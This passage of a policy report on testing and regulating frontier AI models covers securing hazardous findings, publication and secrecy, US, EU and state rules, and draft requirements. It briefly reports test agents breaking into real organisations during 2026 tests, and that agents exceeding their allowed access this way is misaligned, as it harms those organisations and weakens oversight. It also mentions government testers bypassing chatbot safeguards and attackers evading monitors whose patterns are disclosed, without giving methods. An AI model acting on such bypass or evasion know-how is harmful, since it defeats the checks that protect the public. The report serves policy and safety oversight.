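|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic computer security |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Normal practice at a well-run company, with access only for those who need it |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Formal classification, separate compartments, checks for insider risk, divided networks and vetted suppliers |
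| 4 | Most operations by capable states | Isolated systems and buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Stricter versions of the same measures, some of which may need government help and years of preparation |

Level 5 is still more of a goal than an established practice. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* only in May 2026.

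The helpful-only model is a set of weights, so the 2024 report applies to it directly. RAND considered weights comparatively practical to protect, partly because they are so large. If a developer limits a server's outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, which gives security staff time to notice. At that rate, a two-page description of a jailbreak would get out in a fraction of a second, and an employee could also memorise it.

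Findings are therefore more like know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can give away an important method in a short conversation or by leaving it on a screen. They mainly recommend dividing information into compartments, so that the complete picture exists in as few places as possible. They wrote about training methods, but the same approach should work for findings. One team could hold the jailbreak and another the biological assessment, with only a few people able to see both.

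The right level depends on who would gain from the material, which may not match how frightening it is. A state with its own weapons scientists would learn little from instructions for growing a known pathogen, but a terrorist group might learn a lot, so Level 3 could be enough for those instructions. A helpful-only model that can find unknown software flaws is valuable even to the most capable states, so it needs Level 4 or 5.

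#### Can a small evaluator meet the standard?

A nonprofit with 15 staff can reach Level 2, but not Level 4 or 5. It could probably meet Level 3 for one room and a few computers, though this would take a large part of its budget. If two security specialists and a yearly audit cost $600,000, a group with an annual income of $3 million would spend a fifth of it on them, while a frontier developer could easily afford them.

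Requiring every evaluator to meet Level 4 would therefore leave most testing to developers and governments. It would be better to limit what small evaluators hold. They can test the helpful-only model on the developer's systems or in a government facility, and take away only notes that omit the hazardous details. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security supports NIST's suggestion of sharing some findings with a limited group, but wants NIST to add that the information and any platform for sharing it must meet suitable cybersecurity standards. It is concerned that a collection of sensitive findings would attract hostile states and groups. That risk is another reason for small evaluators not to build their own archives.

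The disadvantage is that the developer then controls the evidence. An evaluator can partly address this by publishing a hash of its full report on the day it finishes. If the developer changed a single word, the report would no longer match the hash. The hash reveals nothing useful as long as the report is long or contains some random text. A government body could hold a second sealed copy in case the developer deletes the report.

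### What a developer can still publish

Most information about how good a test was is safe to publish. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to chemical and biological tests. It covers what developers' reports on new models should include about what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. These details let readers judge whether a low score is meaningful, and the developer can provide them without publishing dangerous questions. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra shows this is practical, because it gave these details for its biological tests without publishing a recipe.

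STREAM focuses on benchmarks, so for a red-teaming campaign, a developer should also publish the record that AI 800-1 suggests keeping, along with the number of findings at each severity level. If the developer leaves anything out, it should explain why.

Some reports need redactions, which readers cannot judge for themselves. An outside reviewer who has read the full text can publish a short statement with the report. For example, the reviewer could write that the developer removed eleven passages, of which eight contain technical details about weapons, two describe unrepaired flaws and one contains customer data. The reviewer should also say whether the full text supports the report's conclusions and whether any redactions seem unjustified.

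This is useful only if the reviewer considers the redactions. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report did not, so readers had to take Anthropic's word that it was right to leave out some of the evidence. The reviewer also needs the right to disagree in public, which METR has under its later agreement with the company.

### Secrecy can hide a weak test

The argument for secrecy is strongest when publishing by mistake can't be undone. A developer can release a withheld finding later if it turns out to be harmless, but it can't take back dangerous instructions once they are public. When experts disagree about whether a finding is dangerous, it makes sense to keep it secret while they resolve the question.

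But the same secrecy can hide bad work, because outsiders can't tell a thorough test from a cursory one if the developer shares no details. Mistakes in a secret test also last longer because fewer people can spot them.

Secrecy can also distort the public record without anyone lying. Suppose a developer runs twelve tests, publishes the nine with reassuring results, and withholds the other three as too hazardous to release. Outsiders then see a perfect record. To prevent this, the developer can publish a list of planned tests before it starts, and afterwards state how many results it is withholding and in which fields. An attacker might infer from the number of withheld results that a model is worth trying, but wouldn't learn how to misuse it, and attackers will try the leading models anyway.

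Some descriptions of methods are sensitive. For example, if a developer explains exactly which patterns its monitors look for, attackers can avoid those patterns. An outside reviewer can check such details privately, and the developer can publish how often the monitors caught a staged attack.

The developer shouldn't make the final decision about what stays secret, because it benefits when alarming results stay hidden. Reporting to a government agency isn't a complete solution either. NIST's testing centre has stopped publishing its research, so a finding sent only there may never reach the public in any form. For each withheld finding, the developer should name an outside body that can see it and set a date, perhaps a year away, for the secrecy to end unless that body agrees to extend it. The body would keep extending secrecy for a toxin recipe, but not for a jailbreak that stopped working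 months ago.

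## What regulators ask for now, and what they could ask

AI 800-1 is voluntary. Binding rules on testing frontier models come mainly from the European Union and a few US states. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements and has kept the most important one secret.

### The federal framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

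The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts reportedly set the access period at 90 days, and that the order has no criteria for choosing partners.

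The testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities. They don't ask developers to test anything themselves, hire outside evaluators or report incidents.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the agencies finished the framework by the August deadline. But the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials on 4 August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

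Attempts to get the text released have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House cyber office still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which tests American models before release.

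#### Is it really voluntary?

Ten days after signing the order, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites these events to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The center is a left-leaning advocacy group, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made much the same argument in June.

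The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security adds that the president could not have created a licensing system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the order's disclaimer covers only that section and does not prevent the government from using export controls. A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market has good reason to accept the government's next request.

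A developer can't prepare evidence for a standard it hasn't read. Outsiders also can't tell what had to be shown about GPT-5.6 during those 12 days, or whether the same would have been required for another company's model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with the president. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

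- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The last two layers go further than the June order because they bring in an outsider and give someone with authority over the company a duty to act. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. The four layers also set no capability thresholds and don't require companies to publish results or send them to the government. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultancy for a week and sending the report to its board.

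The signatories plan to meet to develop standards, and they accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline around 1 February 2027.

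### The rules that bind

**The European Union.** Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

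The Act does not specify how hard the testers must try. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to define levels of risk in advance, elicit a model's full capabilities and test how well their safeguards work.

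Signatories also agree to use independent external evaluators, with two main exceptions. They don't have to if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is easy to abuse, because a company could offer short deadlines and poor access, then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator accepted.

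California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can probably comply by saying so.

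Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million.

Two other California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. The original version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Developers should check the current text and status of both bills.

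**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. Developers operating there should read the current text, especially on outside audits, and not assume that complying with SB 53 is enough.

In this table, "Code" marks duties that apply only to companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice. "Promised" marks voluntary commitments in the accord.

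| Component | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models and thresholds | Required (Code) | Required: developers publish their own | The government sets a classified threshold for hacking | Absent |
| Capability tests | Required (Act) | Required as far as the developer's own framework promises them | Encouraged, for hacking only | Promised |
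| Elicitation | Required (Code) | Absent | Absent from the order | Absent |
| Uplift studies | Encouraged (Code) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguard tests | Required (Code) | Developers describe their approach | Absent | Promised |
| Containment of tests | Partly, through security duties | Absent as a separate duty | Absent | Promised in general terms |
| Outside testers | Required (Code), with exceptions | Developers disclose their role | Encouraged: government access | Promised |
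| Sensitive findings | Public summaries can omit them | Developers can redact them but must give reasons | Government access comes with confidentiality terms | Absent |
| Incident reports | Required (Act) | Required | Absent | To the board only |

The rules on containment are vague, even though several companies' test agents broke into real organisations in 2026. None of them clearly requires a tester to show that the test environment is secure before a run starts.

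### What Congress might add

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Several proposals would make testing or reporting mandatory.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. It could last 30 days and be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

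Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only less strict state laws, so a state could still demand more testing.

A third bill would require periodic checks by independent evaluators. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report that relays Reuters and Politico. An evaluator that found an immediate danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would need a judge's order to stop the model. The company would therefore get a hearing, which Anthropic apparently did not get when export controls were placed on its models.

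The president can veto any of these. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, it would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to succeed. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, might attract that much support. Any bill that does not pass by early January must start again in the new Congress.

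### How voluntary guidance gains force

NIST cannot fine anyone for ignoring AI 800-1, but other institutions can make its guidance matter.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Texas's 2025 AI law goes further and lets a company that finds and fixes its own violation defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's risk framework for generative AI. A legislature could give AI 800-1 the same role without writing any technical rules itself.

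**Procurement** has already made one NIST document binding on contractors. NIST SP 800-171 sets out how to protect sensitive government information on a contractor's computers. The Defense Department wrote it into contracts, and contractors that falsely claim to comply can face fraud cases. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 to settle such allegations.

The June order could have a milder version of this effect. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's analysis, that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

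Banks and insurers can do the same through private contracts, without permission from Congress. A bank that buys access to a model could require its developer to keep the records AI 800-1 suggests, and an insurer could charge more if the developer refuses.

If someone sues a developer for negligence, the court asks what a reasonably careful company would have done. Published guidance is evidence of that, so a developer that never tested its safeguards would have to explain why it ignored a well-known recommendation.

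Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few other tugs had them, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

All these routes work better with a finished and specific document. AI 800-1 still appears to be a draft, and a contract that required only compliance with it would be hard to enforce because each organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

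### Draft requirements

"The developer must conduct adequate red teaming" is a poor rule because the developer and the regulator can disagree indefinitely about what "adequate" means. The requirements below are worded so that an inspector could establish a violation from records. The numbers in them are starting points.

| Component | Draft requirement | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Before testing a new model, the developer files its threat models, its planned tests, the result on each test that will trigger a response, and the response. | A filing dated before the first run, and a log of later changes with reasons |
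| Capability tests | The developer tests a helpful-only version at three or more budgets. The largest is at least what the attacker in the threat model could spend. | Model versions, scores at each budget, and a reason for every failed run |
| Claims of low risk | The developer treats a model as below a threshold only if the upper end of the 95% interval, plus the margin it filed, is below that threshold. | The number of independent tasks, the grader's error rates and the calculation |
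| Safeguards | People who did not build the safeguards spend at least 500 hours attacking the complete product before release. | Time logs, a list of the safeguards that were on, the hours to each universal jailbreak, and the retest |
| Containment | No agent with reduced safeguards runs until someone who did not build the environment has tried and failed to escape from it, and a drill has stopped every agent. | Signed records and shutdown logs dated before the run |
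| Outside testers | If a model is above a threshold, or within the filed margin of it, an evaluator with no other significant business with the developer gets the helpful-only model and its raw reasoning for at least 20 working days. The fee does not depend on the result. | The contract, access logs, and the evaluator's own statement of its working conditions |
| Publication | Within 30 days of release, the developer publishes the result of every planned test or a reason for withholding it. A named outside body receives the withheld results. | A comparison with the original filing, and confirmation from the outside body |
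| Incidents | The developer warns anyone whose systems a test agent entered within 24 hours of detecting it, and tells the regulator within 72 hours. | The times of the first alert and of each message |

The first requirement makes most of the others enforceable, because anyone can compare the published results with the filing. The filing should also cover safeguards. Otherwise a developer could log 500 hours of attacks, find a universal jailbreak, and still release the product without breaking a rule.

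Five hundred hours is enough to find fairly common flaws. If testers of that skill find nothing, the 3/*H* rule puts the failure rate at no more than about one per 170 hours. A public audit suggests that many current products would not last 500 hours. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They bypassed the safeguards and got usable information for an attack from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The office ran too few trials to compare the products. A regulator could publish this kind of result safely by withholding the prompts and methods, as the office did.

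Twenty working days fit within the June order's 30-day window, so an outside evaluator and the government could work at the same time.

The list does not include a general duty to run uplift studies, because a good study takes months and a regulator would have to approve its control group and endpoint for the result to mean much. A regulator could instead require a study when a model crosses a biological threshold and the developer wants to argue that novices would gain little from the model.

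### Objections to standardising

#### The science is too young

Tests can become too easy within a year. If a regulator had written a 2024 benchmark into law, developers might still be running it long after it became too easy. UK AISI also thinks the science is too new for its evaluations to certify a system as safe.

The drafts avoid this by letting developers choose the test and requiring a record of how hard they tried. The drafts should also expire unless the regulator renews them, perhaps every 18 months, so that someone has to check whether they still make sense.

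Jake Taylor, who set up NIST's testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for consistent checks against public safety benchmarks. Shared methods would make developers' results easier to compare. But a regulator should keep the questions private so they don't leak into training data.

The objection is partly right, because nobody knows the score at which a model becomes dangerous. A regulator can check that a developer set a threshold and kept to it, but can't be confident that the threshold is right. Standardising the process is justified now, but a single legal pass mark for biology or hacking would be premature.

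#### Smaller and open-weight developers pay more

A $3 million deep probe is 6% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year and 0.015% for one that earns $20 billion. Large companies may even welcome the burden. OpenAI called in June for mandatory testing before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that it did so partly out of concern for safety and partly out of business interest, because such reviews favour well-funded companies.

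The best approach is to tier the duties by capability. Every developer above a modest size would run a cheap automated screen, and only models that came near a capability threshold would need deep probing and outside testers. The laws now in force use rougher measures. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and California's revenue limit excuses a company with low revenue from the main duties even if its model is very capable. A regulator could use computing power to decide which developers must run the screen, then use the results to decide which models need further testing.

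Tiering does not help a small company whose model is dangerous. The government could pay for part of the testing, but the company should not be able to skip it, because the harm to a victim is the same whatever the developer's size.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint about the safeguard requirement. Five hundred hours of attacks on a filter prove little if users can remove the filter from their own copies. For these models, the regulator should replace that test with one in which skilled testers fine-tune the model and measure what it can then do. Some open models that would be acceptable behind a company's filters will fail this harder test. That is a real disadvantage, but it exists because nobody can recall published weights.

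#### Checklists invite minimal compliance

A developer could buy 500 hours from testers with no relevant skill, or choose an easy set of tasks and file it on time. Developers could game every requirement in the table in similar ways, and more detailed wording would mostly give them more details to work around.

Random checks are a better remedy. Suppose a developer reports twelve tests, three of them deliberately weak. If the regulator has another team repeat two tests at random, it has about a 45% chance of picking at least one of the weak ones. If the team repeats four, the chance is about 75%. The second team checks whether it can quickly and predictably get a better score, so good paperwork doesn't protect a developer whose tests were weak.

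This needs a regulator with skilled staff and a penalty large enough to matter. NIST's centre has $10 million a year, and a $1 million fine costs less than one deep probe. If the regulator is weak, the objection is largely right, although journalists, courts and employees could still compare even a minimal record with the facts.

#### Review delays release

Industry representatives argued that a longer review period in the June order would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. A delay can also reduce safety, because defenders have to wait for a model that finds software flaws. If open models are only four months behind, a 60-day review would use up half the time defenders have to prepare.

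Most of the delay is avoidable. Developers can test checkpoints and file their plans during training, leaving only the final version to confirm before release. Defenders can get early access while the review continues, as the June order allows for trusted partners after the government's period of access.

A firm deadline for the regulator also helps, depending on what happens if it is missed. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer could then deploy. This stops an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an agency with too few staff would in effect approve models it had never examined. A regulator could publish a list of every model released this way, finish the reviews afterwards, and have the power to ask a court to restrict a model if the results are bad. That would be too late for an open-weight model, so its developer should have to wait for the review to finish but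 have the right to go to court if the agency stalls.
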